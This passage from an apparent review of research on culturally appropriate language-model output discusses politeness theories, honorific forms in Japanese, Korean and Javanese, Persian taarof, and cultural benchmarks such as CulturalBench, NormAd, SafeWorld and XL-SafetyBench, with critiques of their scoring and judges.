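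Both theories have problems as general accounts. Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a way to manage threats to face, but Japanese speakers have to choose a polite or plain form even when nothing threatens anyone's face. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto gave the example "Today is Saturday", which ends differently when said to a friend than when said to a superior. Sachiko Ide argued that such choices come from *wakimae*, a sense of one's place in the situation, and not from weighing a threat. Brown and Levinson's theory also doesn't easily explain rituals in which imposing is polite, such as insisting that a guest eat more.

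Hall's distinction tends to put whole countries at one end of a scale, although people everywhere are blunt in some settings and indirect in others. In 2008, Peter Cardon reviewed 224 articles on business communication and found that researchers had tested few of the claims based on the distinction. The existing tests often failed to support those claims, particularly claims about directness.

Developers can still use distance, power and imposition as a list of things to find out. These overlap with the social elements in Liu and colleagues' inventory of culture and with "interpersonality" in CALM. The generalisation that Japan is high-context is much less useful, because it doesn't describe any particular reader.

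### What "be indirect" leaves open

Suppose the engineer's norm bank says "be indirect when you refuse an invitation". Her best wording still depends on who invited her, how well they know each other, how much the refusal costs the host and where she writes it. These examples are illustrative:

| Situation | A suitable refusal |
|---|---|
| A senior colleague invites her in a private message | Regret first, then a brief reason and an offer to visit another time |
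| The host is a fellow junior | "Can't make it, sorry! Have a great evening" |
| The senior colleague is also an old friend | A warm, joking apology, since elaborate deference might seem cold |
| He has asked her to give a speech at the dinner | A fuller apology, plenty of notice and perhaps a replacement |
| He invited the whole team in a group chat | Short thanks in the chat, with the reason in a private message |

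"Indirect" can also mean several things, which Tenzer and colleagues separate using a coding scheme by the linguists Juliane House and Dániel Kádár. One category is how openly the speaker states the intention, from "I'm asking you to clean the kitchen" to "You've been busy here, haven't you?" Others cover softening words and the reasons or apologies around the main point. A request can therefore be quite open and still very deferential.

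The polite response to an offer can differ even within one country. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) describes two offers of a drink in Iranian workplaces. When a boss offers an employee coffee, the employee should decline at first. When an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers the chief executive some, declining could seem disrespectful. A model that had learned only to decline first offers would get the second case wrong.

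### Five e-mails from English into Japanese

Tenzer and colleagues tested how far a better prompt can improve the wording. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional e-mails from a subordinate to a supervisor. The e-mails asked for a deadline extension, declined an event outside working hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending wrong data and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each one with three prompts:

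- **The naïve prompt** only asked for a translation into Japanese.
- **The audience-targeted prompt** gave the model the role of an experienced business translator. It stated that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite and respectful tone.
- **The instructional prompt** added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as using surnames with job titles, opening with set phrases, showing humility and avoiding direct refusals.

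A native Japanese speaker then labelled phrases in the e-mails using House and Kádár's scheme. The table shows how often some of the features appeared across all five e-mails.

| Feature | English original | Naïve | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrases centred on the speaker ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers, as in "terribly sorry" | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
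| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Apologies that introduce another act | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Attempts to secure agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the reader produced the clearest changes, and the etiquette rules added job titles and more self-deprecation. But the translations did not become consistently less direct, even though the instructional prompt described Japanese communication as frequently indirect. The evidence is weak because each set of five e-mails had at most six phrases labelled for directness, but it suggests that the word "indirect" mainly made the translations more deferential.

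Next, 50 native Japanese speakers read all fifteen translations without seeing the English. They rated from 1 to 7 whether the politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and whether they would go along with the e-mail.

| Average rating | Naïve | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Intention to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

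Readers found the translations from both fuller prompts significantly more appropriate than the naïve ones. Only the instructional prompt significantly raised their intention to comply, and the two fuller prompts did not differ significantly. The improvements are small, and without a human translation for comparison, it is hard to know how much improvement was possible. Tenzer and colleagues averaged the ratings for politeness, directness and formality, so the result doesn't show which of the three improved.

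The naïve prompt did not mention that the writer was addressing a superior, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model about the relationship rather than about Japan.

### One request, category by category

In the extension e-mail, the writer asks for two more days for a report because a data dashboard is out of date. The dashboard's owner has promised to update it within 24 hours. The writer apologises for any inconvenience and promises to learn the update schedule. The last column below gives the general pattern across the five translated e-mails, except for the self-deprecating phrase, which comes from the extension e-mail.

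| Category | English e-mail | Japanese translations |
|---|---|---|
| Alerter (how the writer addresses the reader) | First name | First name with *-san* or *-sama* (naïve); surname with the same endings (audience-targeted); surname with a job title (instructional) |
| Perspective | "I'm writing" | The pronoun disappears |
| Directness | "I'm writing to request" | Little change |
| Downgraders (softening) | "Unfortunately" | The instructional version adds "my failure to check properly" |
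| Upgraders (strengthening) | A plain apology | Stronger regret and thanks |
| Supportive moves | A reason, an apology and thanks | The reason stays, and thanks that presume agreement disappear from the fuller versions |

The phrase "my failure to check properly" changes the e-mail's meaning as well as its tone. The English original blames an outdated dashboard and does not say that the writer failed to check anything. A Japanese supervisor may read the phrase as ordinary humility, but the writer has admitted a fault in writing, perhaps without knowing it. The raters could not object to the change because they never saw the original. A translation tool could reduce this risk by showing the user, in English, any admission or promise it has added.

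### "Quite" in Britain and America

Misunderstandings that look like differences in politeness can have other causes. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) studied how British and American people (not language models) interpret "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". In the first experiment, 49 people read short dialogues and judged how strongly the speaker meant a word such as "boring" or "helpful". British participants took "quite" to be weaker than Americans did, mainly with negative words like "boring", and took "very" to be stronger.

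In a second experiment, a narrator made the same statements, so no character had a reason to be polite. The difference between the two countries disappeared for "very" but remained for "quite". In a third experiment, participants rated how polite each remark was. These ratings helped predict how people interpreted the words, but differences between the two countries' ratings did not explain the differences in interpretation.

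Machino and colleagues then built a formal model in which listeners work out why a speaker chose one phrase over another. Here *w* is the phrase, *s* is the true state of affairs (how boring the meeting was), and ∝ means "is proportional to".

1. A literal listener considers only the states that fit the phrase: L₀(s | w) ∝ meaning(w, s) × P(s), where P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand.
2. A speaker weighs being informative and being kind against the effort of adding a word: U(w, s) = a × ln L₀(s | w) + b × kindness(w) − cost(w).
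3. The speaker usually chooses phrases with a higher U: S(w | s) ∝ e^U.
4. The real listener reasons backwards from the phrase: L₁(s | w) ∝ S(w | s) × P(s).

Suppose a meeting was either mildly or extremely boring, with equal probability. "Boring" fits both cases, but for an American "quite boring" fits only the extreme one. Suppose also that *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the cost of "quite" is 0.2. After an extremely boring meeting, "boring" has a U of ln 0.5, or −0.69, and "quite boring" has a U of −0.2, so the speaker adds "quite" 62% of the time. A listener who hears only "boring" puts the chance of a mildly boring meeting at 73%. If the cost of "quite" is 1, speakers leave it out more often, and that chance falls to 63%. A British listener who thinks "quite boring" means "fairly boring" would draw the opposite conclusion.

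The researchers used the model to test which of these quantities differ between the two countries. Letting only the meaning of "quite" differ gave most of the improvement in fit that came from letting all the meanings differ. The penalty for adding a word and the weight on being informative also mattered. Removing the kindness term made almost no difference.

Politeness may still matter. Machino and colleagues used a single politeness weight for each country, and they warn that this may have hidden differences between regions and classes. But a norm bank that explained the British "quite" by saying that the British are polite would probably mislead a model. A dictionary note that the word often weakens a criticism in British English would be more useful.

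### Telling three failures apart

A model may produce an unsuitable message because it has not learned the convention, because it misidentifies the relationship between the people involved, or because it generates the wrong form despite getting both right. A developer can usually find the cause by supplying the missing information one piece at a time.

| Failure | Example | How to check | Remedy |
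|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the convention | Accepting a ritual offer at once | State the convention and see whether the reply improves | Written norms with examples, or training |
| Misreading the relationship | Writing to a superior as if to a friend | State who the reader is | Ask the user, or let the user specify the relationship |
| Writing the wrong form | Using a humble verb for a client's actions | State both and inspect the wording | Check the forms with a separate program, or train on them |

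### Not knowing the convention

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 role-play scenarios to test models on taarof. Each scenario specifies the setting, the two roles, the background, the opening remark and the expected kind of reply.

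In situations that called for taarof, five models from 2024 replied appropriately 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 82% for native Persian speakers, 60% for people of Iranian heritage and 42% for non-Iranians. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations, so a general instruction to be polite would not have closed the gap.

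Some models had more knowledge than their English replies suggested. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o improved by a similar amount. For Llama 3, the researchers also compared giving examples in the prompt with two kinds of training.

| Llama 3 | Appropriate replies where taarof is expected (%) |
|---|---|
| No help | 37.2 |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6 |
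| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0 |
| DPO | 79.5 |

Twelve examples worked nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning, so they are a sensible first step. DPO brought the model close to native speakers and slightly improved its replies where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything. But that improvement amounts to only two of the 27 such scenarios in the test set.

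Real taarof can continue through several rounds of offer and refusal, but each scenario has only one reply, so the test can't show whether a model would stop insisting at the right point or recognise a sincere refusal. Some replies also matched the expected behaviour for a bad reason. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's meal on the grounds that men customarily pay, although the taarof norm in that scenario applies to both sexes. A written norm should include its reason, so that the model is less likely to supply a stereotype instead.

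### Misreading the relationship

No norm bank records that the engineer's colleague is about to become her manager. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) handles such missing facts with two small trained models that run before a third model writes the reply. The first lists the relevant details of the situation and marks each as observed, inferred or unknown. The second decides whether an unknown detail could change the reply, and if so asks the user one question. For the housewarming, it might ask whether the colleague invited her personally or the whole team.

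Native speakers ranked three replies to each of ten scenarios, which had matched Chinese and Japanese versions. One reply came from the writing model alone ("Direct"), one from the same model with a general instruction about relationship, channel and tone ("Rule"), and one from PragAlign. A lower average rank is better.

| Method | Chinese: average rank | Chinese: ranked first | Japanese: average rank | Japanese: ranked first |
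|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 15.6% | 1.87 | 30.0% |
| Rule | 2.08 | 33.3% | 2.17 | 30.0% |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 51.1% | 1.97 | 40.0% |

PragAlign ranked significantly better than both alternatives in Chinese, but the three methods did not differ significantly overall in Japanese. Only three people judged the Japanese replies, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, though none of them ranked PragAlign above both alternatives on average. The Chinese result is firmer because it held for eight of the nine raters. However, the statistical test treated their 90 rankings as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

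When PragAlign asked a question, it also received an answer, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Zhong and Hachisuka do not report these cases separately, so the benefit could come mostly from the extra information and not from a better reading of the situation. Either explanation gives developers a reason to have the model ask. The general instruction performed weakly, which is consistent with the problem with "be indirect", because telling a model to consider the relationship does not tell it what the relationship is.

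### Writing the wrong form

Honorifics make this failure easy to see because a single word or ending can be wrong. *J-UniMorph* (2024) lists the three main types of *keigo*, the Japanese honorific system, as polite, respectful and humble. To say that someone is going somewhere, a speaker can use the respectful verb *irassharu* for a client and the humble verb *mairu* for herself. If she swaps them, she raises herself above the client, even though both verbs are formal.

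Korean verb endings show the speaker's relationship to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) describes six speech styles, four for formal speech and two for people on closer terms, though two of the formal styles are becoming less common. Writers in Hindi and Bengali must choose how much respect to show the person they are writing about. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) tests whether models repeat Wikipedia's inconsistent choices.

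Javanese has four main levels. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, give these versions of a sentence saying that Srini eats *pecel*, a vegetable dish, from a leaf plate:

| Level | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Ngoko (informal) | Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk |
| Ngoko Alus (informal but respectful) | Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambenge pincuk |
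| Krama (formal) | Mbak Srini nedha pecel ajangipun pincuk |
| Krama Alus (formal and most respectful) | Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambengipun pincuk |

The verb *dhahar* honours Srini, while the ending *-ipun* in place of *-e* makes the speech more formal towards the listener. The speaker makes these choices separately, so a single instruction to "be respectful" could produce the wrong combination of verb and ending.

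Farhansyah and colleagues gave models the social roles of two speakers, such as a student and a teacher, and asked for one line from each. GPT-4o chose the right level of formality for the first speaker in 43.1% of 160 scenarios, and in 42.5% when the prompt also explained when to use each level. Explanations did not consistently help the other six models either, and all of them favoured the informal level. The prompts with explanations gave both the speakers' roles and the rules, so many of these errors were probably failures to produce the right form. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

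In a Japanese experiment, Braun (2026), *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, looked for the same failure inside a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A simple classifier could use the model's hidden states to identify, with 96% accuracy, the level of politeness a scenario required. But when choosing between two continuations, the model preferred the correct one in only 55% of scenarios of one type and 34% of the other.

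These results weakly suggest that the model represents the situation but then produces the wrong words. Braun wrote the 56 pairs of scenarios himself, and the classifier may have picked up incidental differences in their wording, as he concludes it did in a similar test of refusals. The figures are also inconsistent. Braun reports that the model's preference changed with the scenario in 93% of pairs. In those pairs it must have been right both times or wrong both times, so the two accuracy figures should differ by at most 7 points, but they differ by 21.

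Honorific forms are regular enough for much simpler software to check. Farhansyah and colleagues' dictionary-based program identified the level of 88.4% of Javanese sentences, and a small fine-tuned model identified 95.7%. GPT-4o identified 53.5% without training for the task. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, found a similar weakness in model judges, which confused two neighbouring Korean styles. Adding a program that checks sentence endings raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94. A developer could run the same kind of check on a draft and have the model rewrite any sentence that fails. The developer would still have to specify which style the relationship calls for.

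### When tone changes with the language

A model's manner can also vary between languages without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analyses 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to joke and to praise people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. However, Claude also labelled the conversations, and what it counts as warm may vary between languages.

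Anthropic does not know how much of this variation is desirable. Some of it may reflect real conventions, and some may come from uneven training data. Its example is two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of the plan's quality. A convention can reasonably affect how a model words a criticism, but it should not affect how good the model judges the plan to be. A developer could check this by asking for a numerical score along with the comments. If the same plan consistently scores higher in Hindi than in Russian, the language is affecting the judgement as well as the tone.

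## Measuring whether output is culturally appropriate

Comparing a model's answers in Hindi and Russian can reveal an inconsistency, but it can't show which answer suits its readers. Researchers have built many tests to find that out, and a "cultural" score from one of them may measure any of four abilities. Suppose a tester wants to know how a model handles the taboo on giving clocks:

| Ability | What the tester asks | What earns credit |
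|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Which of these four gifts do people in China avoid? | Choosing the clock |
| Judging an act | In China, Wei gave his host a clock. Was that acceptable? | Answering "no" |
| Giving advice | I'm in Shanghai and I've bought my colleague a clock. What should I write on the card? | Mentioning the problem with the clock |
| Adapting unprompted | A request in Chinese for a housewarming present, with no country named | Suggesting something suitable |

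The survey alignment score used for CNCA measures none of these, since it compares opinions.

### Recalling facts

For *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), people from 45 countries and regions wrote questions from their own experience, and five people from each place checked them. One question is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). The easy version is multiple choice with four options. In the hard version, the model judges each option true or false separately and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time on the easy version and 6.25% on the hard one.

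In the 2025 revision, OpenAI's o1 was the best of 29 models. It scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one, compared with 92.4% for people. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the hard version counts a question as correct only if the model gets all four true-or-false judgements right. A model that got each judgement right 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 61% of the time. But scores on the easy version are also too high. Chiu and colleagues scored 40.4% on it with a program that ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name.

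On the hard version, models averaged only 20.9% on the 142 questions with more than one right answer, compared with 49.6% on the rest. For example, a model asked what utensils Chinese people usually use may accept chopsticks but reject spoons. People's scores differed by only 6.1 points between the two kinds of question. Models released since o1 may have closed much of this gap.

### Judging a described act

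*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) takes etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews. GPT-4 Turbo turned the norms into 2,633 short stories. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested has to answer "yes", "no" or "neutral" when asked whether this is acceptable. For Egypt the expected answer is "no", because a guest should leave a little food to signal abundance and appreciation.

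When the prompt named only the country, the best models of early 2024 got 51% to 56% right. Adding a general value, such as respect for the host's effort, raised this to between 59% and 63%. When the prompt stated the norm itself, GPT-4 got 87.6% right and the next best model 81.8%. Two graduate students got 95.6%. GPT-4's score is doubtful because GPT-4 models also wrote and checked the test stories.

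Models did worst on stories labelled "neutral", which neither follow nor break the norm in the prompt. Even when given the norm, the best models averaged 42% on these stories, while the two students got 98%. In one story, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the norm is about complimenting the food. Some of the models' errors are understandable, since sharing lunch is plainly acceptable and "yes" is a natural answer. But the students recognised that the norm was irrelevant, and a model that can't do this may apply a retrieved norm to situations it doesn't cover.

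Newer models still score low on this kind of test. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on items adapted from NormAd. Their average score was only 44% better than chance, or about 48% correct if chance was one in three. This was the smallest improvement over chance of any ability compared this way. The benchmark may exclude the easiest NormAd items, so the score isn't directly comparable with the 2024 scores.

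### Giving advice in open answers

*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) consists of 2,342 requests about norms and laws in 50 countries. A typical subject is a green hat, which is an ordinary gift in many places but offensive in China, where it suggests that the wearer's partner is unfaithful. There are four kinds of request, each of which calls for a different response:

- Someone has broken a norm in a named place, and the model should point this out.
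- The request names no place but describes something that would offend in several, and the model should cover them.
- The request compares cultures or imposes one group's rules on another, and the model should decline.
- Nobody has broken any norm, and the model should simply help.

Yin and colleagues scored whether the model gave the right kind of response. They also used Coverage and Faithfulness, two measures that Zhang and colleagues later adapted for NORMCRAFT. Another measure, factuality, is the share of norms in an answer that a model with web search could verify.

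GPT-4 Turbo had the highest Coverage of the eleven existing models, at 38%, but it gave the right kind of response only 28.5% of the time, and none of the eleven did better than 29.5%. About 31% of the requests were harmless, so a model that treated every request as harmless would have scored about 31%. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse to compare cultures, since someone moving abroad may have good reason to ask. Coverage was much higher in the NORMCRAFT experiments of 2026, but those used a different judge and only part of the benchmark.

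### Adapting without being asked

Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, studied what models change in their output when a prompt names a nationality but does not ask for any adaptation. They gave six models prompts like "Write a children's story about honesty for a Japanese kid in English", varying the topic and covering 193 nationalities. They also asked for explanations of 345 subjects, from elections to inertia.

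The outputs differed more between nationalities than between repeated attempts for the same nationality. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children, for example, often featured temples, peacocks and a boy called Raj. But countries with similar values in surveys did not get noticeably similar text.

These measures detect variation but can't show whether it is appropriate. The most distinctive words in GPT-3.5's stories for Nigerian children included "simba", the Swahili word for "lion". Few Nigerians speak Swahili, an East African language, so the word is probably a mistake, yet it counts as adaptation in a measure based on distinctive words.

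Veselovsky and colleagues removed the country names from CulturalBench questions and also used new questions that name no country, such as "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?", with rakı and whiskey among the options. The language of the question is then the main clue to where the user lives. This is closer to an ordinary request, but removing the country can leave a question without a clear answer. One asks which festival best expresses "the collective cultural identity", and the options include a potluck and a national holiday.

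Pawar and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had put less effort into testing whether models detect a cultural context by themselves. The largest recent attempt, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, May 2026), covers ten countries. Native speakers helped choose 200 local sensitivities, such as the Turkish taboo on throwing away bread. For each sensitivity, the researchers prepared a short request in which the user unknowingly plans to violate it, and five longer requests that mention the plan only as a detail of a larger task. A model judge then marked whether each relevant answer recognised the problem.

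### When models know but do not act

The table gives results, as percentages, for ten leading models of early 2026. "Attack success" comes from a separate part of the benchmark and is the share of disguised harmful requests that got at least some help.

| Model | Problem noticed, short request | Problem noticed, longer request | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 43.4 |
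| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9 | 64.4 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.9 | 60.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.3 | 42.8 | 59.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8 | 13.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8 | 11.5 | 92.0 |

Every model detected fewer problems in the longer requests, and the average detection rate fell from 83.2% to 49.9%. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored almost the same on the short requests but 39 points apart on the longer ones, a difference that a test using only short requests would not have shown.

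The cause may not be specific to culture. Choi and colleagues point out that the two kinds of request also differ in length and framing. A model that overlooks a taboo in a long request might also overlook a wrong date, which researchers could test by hiding ordinary mistakes in the same requests.

All ten models did worst on symbolic taboos and gifts, the category that includes puns like the one behind the clock taboo. In the longer requests, they noticed an average of 31.5% of these problems, compared with 56.3% of legal problems. This is probably because people write laws down more often than they explain why a gift is unlucky.

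SafeWorld found the same gap earlier. GPT-4 Turbo had supplied the norms behind the requests, yet its answers covered only 38% of those norms. Telling it to consider regional differences raised coverage to 42% when the instruction was in the system prompt, but lowered it to 32% when it was in the user's message. Even when the prompt included the right norms, coverage reached only 51%.

Training had a larger effect. Yin and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and bad answers, leaving out every norm in the test. The model's Coverage still rose from 17% to 52%. The training could not have taught it the tested norms directly, so much of the gain probably came from learning to mention norms it already knew. Similar norms from neighbouring regions may also have helped.

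Bhatt and Diaz also conclude that tests of knowledge and tests of use do not correlate, but their experiment doesn't quite show this because it compared the models' text with countries' survey values, not with the same models' scores on a test of knowledge. There is also little reason to expect a country's views on family to affect an explanation of inertia.

### Resistance to harmful requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not make it careful about cultural offence. Across the ten models, those that were easier to attack tended to notice fewer of the problems in longer requests (correlation −0.74), but three models with publicly available parameters largely account for this result. Among the other seven, the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both noticed most of the cultural problems, but attacks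 succeeded 2.8% of the time on Claude and 43.4% on Gemini.

Choi and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the two scores separately, but seven models are too few to prove that the abilities are unrelated. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation between the scores runs from about −0.85 to +0.61. The researchers also kept only attacks that had worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have made newer GPT and Gemini models look easier to attack than other companies' models.

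A low attack success rate can also result from incompetence. The researchers tested 27 smaller or national models, and attacks on the French model CroissantLLM succeeded only 8% of the time, but 63% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent, and it detected none of the cultural problems. Training in the local language did not guarantee cultural awareness. The best of the 27, a Korean model, detected 30% of the problems, while the ten leading models averaged 60% on the same Korean requests.

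### When names and wording look like culture

The example of Raj and his peacock raises the question of how much apparent cultural adaptation goes beyond names. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, about two-thirds of which were stories and news items about 18 occupations. A model extracted cultural markers, such as dishes, festivals, institutions and personal names. Only 6.6% of the stories and news items contained any.

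Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated from 1 to 7 how relevant each marker was to the English-, French- and Chinese-speaking contexts. Markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context matching their own language than for the other two. On this evidence, the models seem to adapt well to each language.

Next, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the language each marker came from, and removed clues one at a time.

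| Version of the marker | Language identified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1 |
| Translated into English | 72.1 |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8 |
| Guessing | 33.3 |

The first figure is unsurprising because Chinese and French are easy to tell apart. The drop after translation and masking shows that much of the apparent difference between cultures lay in wording and names. Feng and colleagues warn that, without such controls, auditors can mistake these surface cues for cultural understanding.

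Still, the masking covered events, places and works of art as well as people, so it could remove names that are themselves cultural content, such as "Thanksgiving", along with names like "Ms. Brown". The 55.8% may therefore understate how much cultural content the markers had. The figure could also be too high, because English markers needed no translation and the classifier may have recognised translated phrasing. The experiment covers only isolated markers, so it can't show whether the plots or the characters' behaviour differed between languages.

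### What reference norms leave out

Most of these tests compare an answer with norms or labels chosen in advance. If several responses would be acceptable but the reference contains only one, the others will score lower. In the engineer's case, the reference norm might be that she should give a reason for declining. A message that proposes another date without giving a reason could be just as polite, but a judge who followed the reference would mark it down.

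The selection of reference answers also favours those that people agree on. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five people who checked it agreed on an answer. This makes the scoring more reliable but removes customs that people within a country disagree about. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant account of each country.

SafeWorld's factuality measure is meant to give credit for correct norms that the reference omits, but it seems to do so imperfectly. GPT-4 Turbo's factuality fell from 61.7% to 56.8% when the researchers gave the model norms that people had already verified. Either the model combined them with worse norms of its own, or the web search failed to confirm some true ones. The second explanation is quite likely for customs that people seldom write about.

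### Judges that share the model's assumptions

A judge model also introduces errors when it shares the misconceptions of the model it scores. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo supplied SafeWorld's norms, wrote its requests and classified the responses, including its own. XL-SafetyBench spreads the work more widely, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the longer requests, Gemini 3 Flash checked them and GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Models from those three companies took the top five places for noticing problems. They may be the best models, but a test built with other companies' models would be stronger evidence of that.

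Choi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with native speakers and found that they agreed on 87.6% of 350 cultural answers. They also compared three judges on a smaller sample, using kappa.

| Pair | Cultural answers | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and a person | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B and a person | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.78 | 0.84 |

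On harmful requests, these two judges agreed with each other much more than with people, which suggests that they share some assumptions. There is little sign of this on cultural answers, but deciding whether an answer flagged a problem is fairly easy. Feng and colleagues asked how relevant a marker was to a culture, and kappa was only 0.28 between the model and people. It was 0.38 between two people, so part of the difficulty lies in the question.

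A judge's instructions can also build in a crude view of culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) had a model judge assign each answer to one of six cultures, one of which was "African". A story for Nigerian children with a lion called Simba would fit that label, even though the name comes from Swahili, an East African language. Researchers have started to test the judges themselves. The benchmark *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can identify cultural errors, and *CuBEs* (2026) examines the limitations of "culture-blind" judges.

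### A sounder test

A better test would start with a varied group of people from the community concerned. XL-SafetyBench relied on two native speakers per country, all with university degrees. For the engineer's message, a tester would want raters of different ages and ranks, including some who receive such messages from junior colleagues. Raters should be able to accept several answers or say that no norm applies, and the results should include how often they disagreed.

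It also helps to separate the reasons for a low rating. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) had people grade open answers on four criteria: the depth of the cultural knowledge, its accuracy, the quality of the Igbo, and whether the answer fitted the situation. A single score would not show a developer which of these to fix. For the same reason, the tester should ask about each norm directly and also set a larger task that requires the norm without mentioning it. Comparing the results would show whether the model needs to be taught the norm or only reminded of it.

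The requests should include cases where the norm does not apply, like the clock for the user's own kitchen. All of XL-SafetyBench's requests contain a problem, so a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests in which a gift would offend and 100 in which it would not:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings when the gift would offend | 90 | 70 |
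| Warnings when it would not | 60 | 5 |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 130 | 165 |

Model A would score higher on a test with only the first kind of request, but most people would find Model B more useful. SafeWorld's harmless requests and NormAd's neutral stories already allow this kind of check, though the result isn't visible in a single overall score.

To control for names and language, testers could show raters some answers with the names replaced and some in translation. If a story for Nigerian children seems Nigerian only when the characters have Nigerian names, the model has adapted very little. Replacing names or translating can also remove real content, so testers should report ratings for both the original and the altered answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* applies a similar control to model judges by translating the same answer into several languages before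 scoring it, so any change in the score comes from the language or the translation.

Model judges would still be useful for scoring large numbers of answers, once the tester has compared their scores with the human raters' scores separately for each community, because a judge whose scores match human ratings for Spain may not match them for Indonesia. Ideally, the judge would also come from a different developer than the model it scores.

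Such a test need not be very expensive. A tester would need 3,000 judgements per community for each model if there were 200 requests in three versions and five raters for each answer. In the marker study by Feng and colleagues, participants typically made 16 judgements in about 17 minutes and earned at least £15 an hour. At that rate, the work would take about 52 hours and cost roughly £780, though whole answers would take longer to judge than single markers. Finding raters may be harder than paying them, especially in small communities with few members on recruitment websites.

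## Whose norms are written down, and when to set them aside

A norm bank usually hides how divided people are. If 60 of 100 people in a town think a guest should refuse food once before accepting it, a model that relies on the record "guests here refuse food once" will be wrong about many of the other 40, and about anyone who later changes their mind. This is the strongest objection to explicit cultural knowledge, because it applies even when researchers collect the norms carefully.

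### Knowledge about a culture and talk about it

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) bases its version of the objection on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people create identities through language and other behaviour. It uses the idea of indexicality, the link between a way of speaking or acting and its social meaning. For example, an American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" probably comes from the Midwest. People know that Midwesterners say "pop", and a shared belief like this can persist after it stops being true. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sport, an image that comes from the city's immigrant industrial workers, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

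Collections mined from online discussion record what people believe about a culture. A post about culture shock in Norway describes the writer's idea of Norwegians, so it is better evidence about the writer's outlook than about Norway. Zhou and colleagues conclude that projects such as CultureBank, CANDLE and CultureAtlas can capture only stereotypes.

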